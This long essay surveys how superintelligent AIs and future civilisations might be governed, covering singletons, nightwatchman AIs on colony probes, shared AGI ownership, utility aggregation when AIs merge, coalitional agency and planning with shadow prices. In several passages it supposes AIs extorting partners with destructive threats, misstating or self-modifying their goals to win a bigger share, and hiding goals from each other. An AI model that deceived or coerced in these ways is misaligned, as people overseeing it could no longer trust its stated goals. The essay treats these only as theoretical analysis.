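Yudkowsky's most disturbing example of life without a singleton was a sadist who owned a star system and filled it with captive minds. One commenter thought a hundred neighbors could make him stop by focusing the light of their own stars into beams and threatening to destroy him.

Yudkowsky asked how the neighbors would know that someone was torturing minds, since a computer full of tortured minds may look exactly like one full of happy minds from outside. The commenter replied that a healthy society can check roughly what its members use their resources for, and that building a torture chamber the size of a solar system would require suppliers, who might notice. This is plausible, but neighbors who agree on what to inspect and when to use force have already set up part of a government.

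Another commenter doubted that the neighbors would spend resources on punishment, because competitors that evolution has shaped to spend everything on expansion would gain nothing from rescuing strangers. The advocate of neighborly punishment answered that the punishers could seize some of the sadist's property. Suppose that an attack uses 1 unit from each of a hundred neighbors and destroys half of what the target owns. If the sadist has 300 units, the neighbors share the remaining 150 and each gains half a unit. But they would gain just as much by attacking an innocent neighbor with 300 units, and they would lose resources by attacking a sadist with only 50. Rewarding punishers this way therefore gives them a reason to find rich neighbors guilty even when they are innocent, and to ignore sadists who own little.

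The advocate also thought that such ruthless competitors might never evolve, because settling the universe takes few generations. If the number of colonies doubles each generation, about 73 doublings are enough to settle 10 billion trillion stars. But this calculation doesn't account for distance, and it holds only if colonists can launch directly at distant galaxies, as Armstrong and Sandberg proposed.

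Neighbors would need an enforcer less if defense were much easier than attack. *Multipolar civilisation* argues that independent powers could then live in peace because attacking would be against their own interests. It draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who described how one state's defenses can look to another like preparations for war. This danger is smaller when defense has the advantage and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. But strong defenses would also make it hard for neighbors to punish anyone, including the sadist.

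The Foresight Institute chapter proposes a more organized system, in which several powers run networks of sensors and automatic defenses that also watch each other. If one network goes rogue, the others must be able to gather enough force to stop it. The sensors would encrypt what they record to limit abuse. The chapter still describes the necessary surveillance as appalling. Hardly anyone has a private reason to do something that looks like a nuclear test, but a small laboratory making a dangerous virus may look like any other.

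The commenter who doubted that competitors would punish abuse also noted that Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a shared moral code with some means of being spread and defended. The commenter who favored punishment by neighbors replied that if the word is that broad, we already live in a singleton and nobody would object to keeping it. That reply goes too far, because Bostrom's definition requires the ability to prevent any threat to the order's supremacy. Countries share many norms today, but no agency can stop a nuclear power from breaking them.

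The dispute is therefore partly about words. If a league of neighbors could reliably stop every violator, including its own members, it would be a singleton even without a capital or ruler. The remaining disagreement is about how enforcement fails. A league has no single point of control for a tyrant to seize, but its members may ignore violations or argue about who should pay for enforcement. A central authority can act without persuading them, though a single fault in it can affect everyone.

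### Why a center might forbid settlement

In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson predicts that a world government might ban independent colonies because it would have so much to lose.

Hanson expects governments to keep growing in scale, as human organizations have done, until a strong world government emerges within a few centuries. People would want it to manage competition between nations, overpopulation and changes in values, especially once artificial life makes natural selection much faster. An independent colony could undo this control by letting its population explode, letting its values drift and building industries that outcompete those at home. It would also lower the status of the people who run the central government.

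Tight control from home would be very hard. Distant colonists would have to wait years for approval, and if they took part in government as equals, every decision would take years. The government also couldn't allow a single lasting failure, because one colony that escapes and keeps expanding can undo its success in controlling all the others. If each colony has a 99.9 percent chance of staying obedient, the chance that none of 1,000 colonies breaks away is only 37 percent. With 10,000 colonies, it is less than 0.01 percent.

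*Governments might prefer bringing resources back* suggests that a government might send machines to collect resources from other stars and return with them instead of settling there, because it could govern colonies around the nearest few stars at most. A civilization that stayed at home would be at a great disadvantage if it met an expanding alien one. Hanson estimates that such a meeting is about a billion years away and doubts that such a distant danger would outweigh more immediate concerns.

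His argument is strongest for a government that manages population, competition and values, since colonies threaten all three. A government that only keeps the peace and protects property has less to lose from colonies. It might let colonists govern themselves as long as they could never return with an army, though that would be hard to guarantee.

### An enforcer on every probe

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) tries to make expansion compatible with central rules by sending an enforcer with the settlers. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only enforces contracts, protects property and defends against outsiders. The proposal appeared in a supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a recommended plan in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040.

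Every probe leaving the solar system would have to carry a superintelligent AI called the nightwatchman. In each new colony, the nightwatchman would stay strong enough to defeat any opponent. It would monitor heavy industry and the creation of other superintelligences, and stop any probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman on board. It would also enforce limits on wasteful racing. The inhabitants would govern themselves as they wished in all other matters.

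Forethought argues that punishment can't replace this kind of prevention, because help from other galaxies would come far too late and those living in each galaxy would prefer to leave the response to others. Some harms might also leave nobody alive to respond. Physicists have not ruled out that someone could trigger vacuum decay, a change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter it reached. If each of 100 billion star systems had a one-in-a-billion chance of triggering it, we should expect about 100 to do so.

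A local enforcer could also make long-distance trade possible. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to run computers full of pleasure, which Andy in the Andromeda galaxy values, and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl in return. If Andy cheats, Earl won't find out for about 2 million years, and will keep his side of the deal the whole time. With a nightwatchman in each galaxy, Earl and Andy could ask for the contract to be binding. Each nightwatchman would inspect nearby computers and make their owner comply.

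The machines would have to agree on what the rules mean. *AI 2040* concedes that even torture and slavery are hard to define, and that advanced AI might have to work out the exact limits. Forethought would allow legitimate authorities to update the rules, for instance after a vote. But in a galaxy 100,000 light-years across, votes from the edge would take about 50,000 years to reach the center, and the result would take as long to return. Making the rules easier to change may also let people with bad intentions change them. Forethought would therefore delay the probes until people have thought carefully about the code.

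The nightwatchmen could also share one design or have many. If they all share a design with a 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw, there is a 1 percent chance that they all fail together. With ten independent designs, each with the same chance of a flaw, it is almost impossible for all ten to fail, but there is a 9.6 percent chance that at least one is flawed. Variety is safer if the main fear is that the machines will turn on everyone, but more dangerous if one unguarded star system is enough to destroy the rest.

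Forethought accepts that the surveillance could conflict with some people's ideas of freedom and privacy. The machines might switch themselves off once every reachable star has an owner and the expansion of the universe has carried galaxies too far apart to affect each other. The distance would contain a disaster such as vacuum decay, but it would not stop anyone from torturing minds in their own galaxy. Forethought says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the machines will enforce only the narrow code, the same kind of guarantee that merging AIs need from a successor.

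### Many owners under one set of rules

Other proposals concern the years before superintelligence. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests that one or more companies develop AGI under a government's safety rules, while people and governments around the world buy shares in them. The host government, probably the United States, could block dangerous products or halt development. It would promise not to nationalize the companies, and some of their data centers would be abroad, where other governments could seize them if the host broke its promise.

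Bostrom compares this plan with a national project using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and approaches 1 when one person has everything. If all Americans shared a nationalized project equally, 95.8 percent of the world's population would get nothing, and the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global stock ownership, which is slightly more equal. But the coefficient describes wealth better than control. In his illustration, some shares carry 1,000 votes each and could go to founders, so a few people might still make the decisions.

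He is not strongly committed to the model and intends it only for the period before full superintelligence. Its appeal is that it relies on existing property law. *On owning galaxies* objects to treating AI shares as claims on the distant future, because superintelligence might wipe out both humanity and its property rights.

Forethought sees a different problem if the first AGI project becomes so powerful that it turns into a world government. Nobody designed corporate governance to control political power, so the chief executive or the largest shareholders might end up ruling everyone. For that scenario, Forethought favors a project run by a coalition of democracies, with temporary rules that members must renegotiate after a fixed number of years. Countries outside the coalition would receive major benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. A companion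 piece, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, uses Intelsat as the model, an international satellite organization that also began under interim terms.

The choice between the two plans depends largely on how fast AI advances. If progress is slow enough for the host government to stay stronger than the companies, Bostrom's plan can keep several owners under a common authority. If one project gains a decisive lead within months, its internal rules may become the world's constitution, and voting rights over those rules would then matter far more than rights to dividends.

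Plural ownership could also let people with different values bargain over the future. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* uses the example of deep ecologists and animal welfarists. Suppose each group has an even chance of winning control of all wild land, and values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0. A contest is then worth 50 to each group on average. If they can find a way of managing the land that both value at 70, both should prefer it to the contest.

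*Convergence and Compromise* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) considers such bargains a more plausible route to a very good future than universal moral agreement. A minority that cares about doing good could trade for what it values most. But the same bargaining power also encourages extortion. Someone indifferent to suffering could threaten to create a great deal of it unless others pay, and the people who care most would be the easiest to exploit. Protecting property would not prevent this, because the extortionist could carry out the threat using only their own computers. To keep trade between people with different values safe, an authority would need at least one rule about what owners may do with their own property.

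## Whether different values and beliefs can be combined into one goal

Unlike owners who trade, owners who merge have to give their successor a single goal. Dai proposed that merging AIs average their utility functions. An earlier theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this kind of average, but only for parties who hold the same beliefs.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose two AIs each maximize expected utility and want to build a successor that does the same. They insist on one condition: the successor must never choose a plan if another plan would be better for one of them and no worse for the other. If they share the same beliefs, Harsanyi's theorem implies that the successor must maximize a weighted sum of their utilities,

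U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the AIs' utility functions and the weights w₁ and w₂ are not negative.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses geometry to show why. Each plan is a point on a graph of one AI's expected utility against the other's. The AIs can also choose between two plans by lottery, which adds every point on the line between them, so the points fill a region with no dents. If nobody can improve a plan for one AI without hurting the other, the plan lies on the region's outer edge. A straight line can touch the edge there without cutting into the region, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

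For example, suppose the AIs have one unit of energy to divide, and each AI's utility is the square root of its share. With equal weights, the successor splits the energy evenly. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it gives about 69 percent to the favored AI. Each pair of weights leads to one split, and the AIs can get any split they agree on by choosing the right weights.

### Where the weights come from

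The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and equal weights aren't necessarily fair because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. If one AI multiplied all its utilities by ten, it would make the same choices, but a successor with equal weights would give that AI 99 percent of the energy.

The AIs therefore have to bargain. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over having no deal. The result doesn't depend on how they scale their utilities. In the earlier example of a possible war over 100 units, one AI could expect 48 units from fighting and the other 32. If each AI values every unit equally, Nash's rule splits the 20 units saved by peace evenly, so they get 58 and 42.

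The result depends on what would happen without a deal, so each AI has a reason to make that outcome worse for the other. Suppose the stronger AI commits to a more destructive war if they reach no deal, and that it could expect 43 units from this war and its rival only 12. Nash's rule now gives the stronger AI 65.5 units and its rival 34.5. The stronger AI gains 7.5 units by threatening something that would hurt them both. One participant in the forum debate about merging thought the hardest part of bargaining was saying exactly how it differs from extortion.

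Once the AIs have a deal, anyone can work out which weights would have produced it, but this doesn't help the AIs reach a deal.

### When a lottery has to decide

Weights work less well if each AI's utility is its share of the energy. The best deals then lie on a straight line, because one AI's loss is always an equal gain for the other. A successor that gives one AI even slightly more weight will give that AI all the energy. With equal weights, the successor doesn't care how it divides the energy, so it has no reason to choose the 60–40 split that the AIs might have agreed on.

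Dai described a similar problem in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. One AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 percent of the universe becomes paperclips, and another gets 1 if at least 60 percent becomes staples. At most one can succeed, and both could fail if, for instance, they fought a ruinous war. If they merged into a successor that gave their goals equal weight, it would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if the difference was tiny. If the AIs know in advance that paperclips have a slight advantage, the staple AI will refuse to merge.

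The AIs can solve this by drawing the weights at random before they build the successor. A fair coin gives each AI about an even chance of getting what it wants, and a 60–40 lottery serves the same purpose as a 60–40 split of the energy. Standard decision theory forbids preferring a lottery to both of its possible results, but the successor never has to do so, because the draw is over before it exists. The lottery solves the mathematical problem but makes the merger harder to enforce, because the AI that loses the draw then has a strong incentive to break the agreement.

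### When the AIs disagree about the facts

The theorem's condition about shared beliefs matters even more. Suppose one of the AIs with square-root utilities thinks rain tomorrow is 90 percent likely, while the other thinks it is 10 percent likely. Neither cares about the weather itself. Dai originally suggested that a successor should average both their utilities and their beliefs. The successor would then think rain was 50 percent likely and split the energy evenly whatever the weather, so each AI would expect a utility of √0.5, or about 0.71.

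Both AIs would prefer a contract that gave 98.8 percent of the energy to the AI that expects rain if it rains, and 98.8 percent to the other if it stays dry. By its own beliefs, each would then expect

0.9 × √0.988 + 0.1 × √0.012 ≈ 0.91.

An efficient merger between AIs with different beliefs therefore includes a bet. How much the successor favors each AI's goals has to depend on whose predictions turn out to be right, even predictions about something as irrelevant to those goals as the weather.

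Averaging beliefs can also make a successor reject a gamble that both original AIs would take. In another of Dai's examples, two AIs find a locked safe, and each is 90 percent sure that it knows the combination, but their guesses differ. Each attempt reduces utility by 2 units and the contents are worth 3 to each AI, so each would expect 2.7 from trying its own guess, which is more than the 2 it would lose. A successor that averaged their beliefs would give each guess a 45 percent chance, expect only 1.35 from an attempt, and leave the safe alone. The AIs would foresee this and refuse to merge.

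But if the real chance of rain is 50 percent, the bet gives each AI an average utility of only 0.55, compared with 0.71 from an even split. The bet lowers the two AIs' total utility whether or not it rains. They both agree to it only because at least one of them is wrong about the chance of rain. Economists call such agreement "spurious unanimity", a term that comes from Philippe Mongin. According to *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022), Mongin showed in 1995 that Harsanyi's theorem fails when beliefs differ, and later traced the failure to this kind of agreement.

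AIs that merge voluntarily will want the bet, because each judges the deal by its own beliefs. Someone designing a successor for the common good might reasonably forbid it.

### Priority shifts toward the better predictor

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, worked out how a successor has to settle such bets over time. It should use each AI's own beliefs to judge how well a plan serves that AI. It should also keep changing how much priority each AI gets, according to the rule

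priority of an AI = its starting weight × the probability it gave to what the successor has since observed.

If the AIs start with equal weights and it rains, their priorities are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. With square-root utilities, the successor divides the energy in proportion to the squares of the priorities. That ratio is 81 to 1, so the larger share is the 98.8 percent in the contract.

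When people's beliefs differ, there may be a plan they all prefer that no fixed weighting of their values would produce. In Critch and Russell's example, a robot divides a cake between Alice, who is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob, who is 90 percent sure that it will be green. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right, each expects 27. A robot with fixed weights gives Alice the whole cake if her share of the weight is above two-thirds, gives it to Bob if her share is below one-third, and halves it in between. The color doesn't affect the division, except perhaps at the exact boundaries, and either way at least one of them expects 20 or less.

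Small disagreements can become decisive if they last. Suppose two AIs merge as equal partners, and every day one says that rain is 60 percent likely while the other says 50 percent. If it rains on 60 of the first 100 days, the more accurate AI will have about 7.5 times the other's priority. If it rains on 600 of the first 1,000 days, the more accurate AI will have more than 500 million times the other's priority, and the merged system will serve almost only that AI's values.

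Once the bets are settled, the losing partner would want to leave the contract. Critch and Russell note that such contracts work only if the parties remain willing to honor them after that point. A complete merger handles this better than a treaty, because the original AIs have shut down and no loser remains to break the deal.

Critch's result applies to disagreements that remain after the AIs know each other's beliefs, but many disagreements won't remain. Suppose two AIs each toss a coin in private and both get heads. Each thinks there is a 50 percent chance that both coins landed heads, and averaging these beliefs still gives 50 percent. But if they tell each other what they saw, both become certain. AIs that can share and check all their evidence may agree about the weather, the value of a factory and much else.

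The systems could still disagree if they started from different assumptions or considered different explanations. Disagreement is most likely where evidence is scarce, as with the effects of a weapon that nobody has used. The value of a merger may depend on those very questions.

Differences in patience cause a related problem. Suppose one AI values each year 10 percent less than the year before, and another values it only 1 percent less. If a successor adds up their utilities with equal starting weights, the patient AI's values will have about 117 times as much influence on the successor's choices for year 50. The successor therefore can't judge a situation without knowing how long ago the merger took place. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) makes the general point in its title. A non-Markovian reward depends on history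 as well as on the present situation.

A single goal is still possible. Critch and Russell show that the ideal successor acts exactly like one agent that doesn't know which of two worlds it lives in. In each world, a different one of the two original AIs has true beliefs, and that AI's utility function is the one that counts. As the successor learns more, it becomes more confident about which world it is in. This goal is coherent, but it isn't the simple average that Dai first proposed.

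### A market with no single goal

A market also combines many goals, and it can be efficient without merging them into one. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) questions a common argument that any system that avoids wasting resources must act as if it maximizes a utility function.

His example is a committee that changes its pizza order only if every member agrees. One member wants pepperoni and another wants mushrooms, so the committee won't exchange a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. Because it refuses both trades, nobody can charge it for a series of trades that ends with the pizza it started with. But no utility function describes its choices, since what it prefers depends on what it already has.

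Wentworth argued that a market works the same way. Its traders never spontaneously redistribute their wealth, and what the market as a whole will buy depends on which traders are rich.

*A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* uses a market for peppers and mushrooms in which Alice cares twice as much about a 1 percent increase in her peppers as about a 1 percent increase in her mushrooms. Suppose Bob has the opposite tastes and there are 100 of each vegetable. If Alice owns 80 percent of the wealth, a pepper costs 1.5 mushrooms. If Bob owns 80 percent, it costs two-thirds of a mushroom. The supply and tastes are the same in both cases, so the price of a pepper in mushrooms depends on how wealth is divided.

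The dialogue also explains how a market can miss out on gains even when nobody can exploit it. Suppose a system refuses to trade one mushroom for a pepper, and also refuses to trade a pepper for two mushrooms. It loses nothing, but accepting both trades would have left it with an extra mushroom. To conclude that a system has a utility function because nobody can exploit it, one has to assume that it doesn't pass up gains like this one.

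### Why the traders might contract toward one goal

Wentworth later changed his mind after the AI researcher Nate Soares persuaded him that members of such a market would not forgo these gains. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) sets out the argument with another pizza example.

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

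Strangers offer John and David random exchanges, and either can veto an offer. John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. Both would rather have pepperoni than mushroom, but they may never get an offer to exchange mushroom directly for pepperoni.

John and David can do better by promising in advance to give up some vetoes. Suppose that over many evenings John lets ten mushroom pizzas become anchovy, and David lets ten anchovy pizzas become pepperoni. The number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, but ten mushroom pizzas have in effect become pepperoni, and John and David each gain 10 units. If one kind of offer comes more often than the other, they can use a lottery to decide which vetoes to give up, so that the two changes balance on average.

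As long as such a gain remains, the members have a reason to sign another contract. Wentworth and Lorell argue that when none are left, the group's choices fit a single utility function. They challenge economists who think most real markets have no such function, arguing that a middleman should then be able to get rich by arranging the missing contracts.

Coase's transaction costs are one answer to the challenge, because a contract may cost more to negotiate than it is worth. In the market of the 2019 argument, people trade goods but can't easily make promises about all their future trades, whereas in the 2023 argument they can. Cheap and reliable contracts between AIs would therefore move a market toward the 2023 case, even if nobody intended to build a single agent.

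The 2023 argument also requires the members to agree on how to share the gains. They must look ahead when they sign, although in the simple model they ignore the future when they trade. They also need similar beliefs about which offers will come. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might repair the argument when beliefs differ. By Critch's result, the group would then move toward a goal whose priorities keep shifting rather than toward a fixed average.

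A group might also collect sure gains without settling all its disagreements. The pepper and mushroom traders could accept both exchanges as a package, because the two together yield a free mushroom, without agreeing on a price for a pepper. A participant in the later debate described a rule for choosing whole plans that lets an agent with such gaps in its preferences avoid doing worse than it could have. But if the group can also use lotteries and takes every available gain, Critch and Russell's geometric argument applies, and the group's choices maximize some weighted sum even if it never chose the weights.

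### Coalitions that keep their members

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who left OpenAI to work independently, thinks the weighted sum is the wrong model for a group whose members can't fully trust each other. In 2025 he proposed a theory of "coalitional agency", in which an agent consists of smaller agents that both cooperate and compete.

His main objection is that a weighted sum requires the members' true utility functions, and often the only way to learn them is to ask. An AI can claim that it would suffer terribly without a large share. Building the successor under joint supervision doesn't fully prevent this, because the AI can change itself before the merger so that the claim is true and an inspection would confirm it. One critic replied that a superintelligent AI could estimate its partner's original goals from historical records and simulations. Ngo doubted this, because an equally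 intelligent partner would be equally good at hiding its goals.

He therefore expects AIs to choose procedures that reward honesty. In the best-known example, one person cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. Neither needs to know how much the other likes cake, and the cutter loses by cutting unfairly. A coalition of AIs might use prediction markets to combine beliefs, auctions to decide whose plan to carry out, and votes to settle which values to pursue. The members would bargain over these procedures rather than every future result, since they can't foresee everything their coalition will face.

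Critics used the geometry behind Harsanyi's theorem to argue that a coalition whose choices don't maximize some weighted sum of its members' utilities is passing up gains, so its members should want a better merger. Ngo accepted that separate decision-makers will sometimes act inconsistently and waste resources, but he argued that an efficient arrangement may put one member in charge and rely on it to keep caring about the others. He compared this to democracies, whose citizens accept some waste from political competition because they wouldn't trust a dictator with the same job.

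Which model is better depends on whether AIs can prove what a successor will want. If they can, they have little reason to tolerate the waste of a coalition, but otherwise a coalition that leaves each member some power is safer for all of them. Ngo's assumption that they can't prove this fits present neural networks better, since nobody can reliably read those networks' goals.

Easy merging could also pressure AIs to simplify their goals, because an AI with a simple, readable goal is easier to merge with. AIs might do this to join a winning coalition, perhaps before they understand what they want. Ngo points to royal marriages that united kingdoms, which worked partly because a royal family's interests were much simpler than a country's. He hopes AIs would coordinate to resist this pressure, because few would want to lose most of what they value.

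Ngo calls his theory vague and tentative. *Hierarchical Agency* describes the lack of good mathematics for agents made of other agents as a critical gap in AI safety. Tanwisuth (2025), in *Wellfounded Arbitration for Coalitional Agency*, addresses one part of the problem by asking when an agent should act on conflicting internal signals and when it should hold back.

### When a group counts as one agent

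In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) treat a group as one agent if assuming that it rationally pursues a goal correctly predicts its behavior, including after someone changes its circumstances. This test doesn't require the group's members to merge or even share a goal.

Their simplest example is a common type of learning program with two parts. An "actor" chooses actions that a "critic" will rate highly, and the critic tries to predict the reward each action will bring. Neither part aims at the reward, but together they act like a single agent that does.

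They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers changed how much individual citizens valued pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. They then tried to predict the results by treating each country as one agent, and compared these predictions with a forecast that ignored the changes.

- **Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting**, which charges voters for the losses their votes cause others: the one-agent model cut the error by 95.0 percent.
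- **Median voting**, in which the middle preference wins: it cut the error by 88.6 percent.
- **Random dictator**, in which one citizen chosen by chance decides: its error was 9.3 percent larger than the baseline's.

So the same citizens can look like one agent or not, depending on how they make decisions. The simulation is a proof of concept that uses a convenient formula for each country's goal, so its percentages are little evidence about real countries or AIs. The result for random dictators still raises a doubt about coalitional agency, because Ngo discusses a way of voting on values in which a random ballot also decides. But in his version members can negotiate compromises first, which might make the coalition more predictable.

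### Whether anyone can count AIs

One participant in the forum debate argued that AIs don't need to merge, because two AIs that can communicate are already indistinguishable from one AI with a different utility function. On this view, it makes no sense to count them.

In a trivial sense, different values and beliefs can be combined into one goal. Whatever two AIs do together, someone could design a single AI that would do the same, or invent a utility function that gives the highest score to exactly those actions. But as Jørgensen and colleagues point out, anything counts as an agent if its supposed goal can be one that all outcomes satisfy equally. We can't use such a goal to predict what the agent will do.

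The claim fails when used to predict behavior. In the earlier example, two AIs each believed they had an 80 percent chance of winning a war. They might still fight and destroy a fifth of their resources, however long they talked. A single AI that valued both sides' shares would not do this.

Two AIs at peace may still behave differently from a single AI that replaces them. Suppose the two divide their resources equally because each could badly hurt the other, and an accident then destroys one AI's weapons. If only the threat of war held the deal together, the armed AI will now take everything. A single successor with a fixed goal of serving both would keep dividing the resources as before. The two arrangements look identical until the accident, so an observer could not tell before then whether there were two AIs or one.

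The claim is closest to true when a binding agreement covers every circumstance, including accidents like this one. Making such an agreement already involves most of the steps of a merger. Communication makes it possible, but the AIs still have to agree on the weights, settle their bets and make sure that neither can back out.

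## Whether a unified system would still need prices

Suppose a merger has left one AI, with one goal, owning every chip and power plant. It has nobody to trade with, but it still has to decide which of its projects run on which chips. Economists spent much of the last century arguing whether a planner could make such decisions well without a market. They had socialist governments in mind, but much of the argument also applies to an AI that owns everything.

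### The calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate in 1920. According to *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025), he argued that capital goods (things used to produce other things, such as steel and cranes) can't have genuine market prices unless people own them privately. Without those prices, a planner can't tell which way of producing something is cheaper.

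Suppose a bridge takes either 100 tons of steel and 20 days of crane work, or 60 tons of steel and 50 crane-days. If a ton of steel and a crane-day each cost $1,000, the second method saves $10,000. If a crane-day instead costs $2,000, the first method saves $20,000. The physical quantities are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to determine which method is better.

Oskar Lange answered in the 1930s that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error. The board announces a price for each good, and the managers of state factories decide how much they want at that price. If they request more than is available, the board raises the price, and if some is left over, the board lowers it. In the earlier data center example, Lange's board would keep raising the rent from $1 until the shortage ended at $5. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández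 Salguero, 2026) points out that this procedure was already an algorithm.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek moved the argument from prices to knowledge. He argued that no single mind ever has all the relevant information, though he granted that a planner who had it would face only a problem of logic. Much of this information concerns passing circumstances, such as an idle machine or a ship about to leave half empty. Statistics lose such details because they lump together goods that differ in place or quality. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" has to make the decisions.

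That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and prices supply it with little communication. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer somewhere in the world because a source has closed or someone has found a new use for it. Tin users see a higher price and use less, without needing to know which happened. The effect spreads to tin's substitutes and to their substitutes, though hardly anyone involved knows the original cause.

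AI has revived the dispute. According to a passage in the Financial Times, a super-AI with data on every transaction would "surely bury Hayek". In Property and Freedom Society's *Ammous debunking the AI can solve the socialist calculation problem nonsense* (2026), the economist Saifedean Ammous replies that the real obstacle is the one Mises identified. He argues that without property, nobody can calculate profit and loss using real opportunity costs, meaning the value of whatever a person gives up. If he is right, no amount of data would remove that obstacle.

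### The prices inside a plan

Some prices exist without property, because they are part of the planner's own problem. Suppose the AI has 100 units of compute and 150 units of energy. Each unit of project A uses 1 unit of compute and 2 of energy and adds 3 to the AI's goal. Each unit of project B uses 1 unit of each and adds 2. If a and b are the amounts of the two projects, the AI has to

maximize 3a + 2b, with a + b ≤ 100 and 2a + b ≤ 150.

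| Plan | Compute used | Energy used | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A: a = 75, b = 0 | 75 | 150 | 225 |
| Only B: a = 0, b = 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Both: a = 50, b = 50 | 100 | 150 | 250 |

The best plan is 50 units of each project, worth 250 in total. With one more unit of compute, the AI could run 49 units of A and 52 of B, for a value of 251. With one more unit of energy instead, it could run 51 of A and 49 of B, also for 251. Each resource therefore has a shadow price of 1, even though nobody has bought or sold anything.

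The AI can use these two numbers to judge a new project without redoing the whole plan. Suppose each unit of project C needs 2 units of compute and 1 of energy. Those resources are worth 3 elsewhere, so the AI should reject C if it adds 2.5 and start it if it adds 4. If C adds 4, the best plan becomes about 67 units of A, 17 of C and none of B, worth about 267 in total. The shadow price of compute rises to 1.67 and that of energy falls to 0.67. Shadow prices are reliable for small changes, but the AI has to recalculate them after a large one.

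Hayek himself wrote that even a single mind with all the data would have to give each scarce resource a number reflecting its importance to the whole plan, and then use those numbers when making small adjustments. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich had already developed a planning method based on such numbers in 1939.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, writes the problem in a general form. The planner chooses quantities y to maximize their total value, v·y, without using more than the available resources x. A table C lists what each product needs. The planner can drop the limits and instead charge for resources at shadow prices λ, which turns the quantity to maximize into

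v·y − λ·(Cy − x).

In the example, both shadow prices are 1, so this becomes 3a + 2b − (a + b − 100) − (2a + b − 150). The a and b terms cancel, leaving 250. Both projects break even, because a unit of A adds 3 and uses resources worth 3, and a unit of B adds 2 and uses resources worth 2.

The AI therefore can't work out from prices alone how much of each project to run, so it has to send out quantities as well. A manager who knew only the two prices would have no reason to prefer 50 units of A to none or 1,000. Lange's board would also struggle, because if it priced compute at 1.01, both projects would make a loss and managers would request none, while at 0.99 both would make a profit and managers would request as much as they could get.

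The difficulty is smaller when each extra unit of compute given to a project adds less than the one before. If x units add 20√x to the goal, the 100th unit adds about 1, so at a price of 1 per unit the manager stops at 100.

A resource that the AI can't use up has a shadow price of zero. With 250 units of energy and 100 of compute, the best plan would be to make 100 units of A, which would leave 50 units of energy idle, so one more unit of energy would be worth nothing. *The Division of Understanding* (2026) applies the same rule to a firm with limited AI capacity. The shadow price of that capacity is the human labor that one more unit would save, and if it is positive, the firm should use all its capacity.

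Shalizi notes that every shadow price can fall to zero only if the planner's wants can be fully satisfied. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can never reach that point. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, expects that energy, land and computing infrastructure may remain scarce after intelligence becomes abundant, so even an AI with modest wants may face scarcity.

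### What shadow prices lack

When the translation service rents a chip for $5, the chip's owner gets $5 to spend, whereas nobody receives a shadow price. A unified system has no owners who get richer by supplying what is scarce. Its projects also have no budgets, so a trivial project can't outbid an urgent one just because it has more money. But a hopeless project can't go bankrupt either, so the AI has to notice the failure and stop it.

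Markets also reward discovery. A trader who finds the half-empty ship can fill it and keep the profit. The shadow prices in the example come only from projects the AI already knows about, so they can't reflect project C until someone thinks of it. If the parts of the system share its goal, they need no reward to look for better projects. The AI must still decide how many resources to devote to the search and which part's guesses to trust. It could track which parts had been right before, but it would have no outside competitors to reveal a mistake that all its parts shared.

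Ammous's objection is weaker against this AI than against a socialist government. In the example, when the AI gives one project an extra unit of compute, it gives up 1 unit of its goal elsewhere. That is a real opportunity cost, and the AI can calculate it without an owner because its goal already sets the value of A at 3 and B at 2.

A planner who serves other people has to find out what they value. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi, 2012) calls this an unsolved problem. People disagree about what an economy should produce, and nobody can vote sensibly on a plan with millions of entries. People also misjudge what they want, so they need a way to respond once they see the results. Markets give producers that feedback, but they give more weight to people with more money.

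An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips could do without buyers, but an AI meant to serve eight billion people might still sell them things to learn what they value. It could first give everyone the same income, which would remove much of the bias toward the rich. The system would then still charge people prices, even if it used only shadow prices internally.

### Why a shared goal still leaves local decisions

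Some reasons for leaving decisions to separate owners disappear when everyone has the same goal. Nobody has to pay the parts of a unified system to work hard, or divide the profits among them. Like the copies in Dai's imagined company, they also have no reason to lie. The planner would not have to deal with factory managers who deceive it about what they have and can make, a problem that Shalizi thinks has no good mathematical solution.

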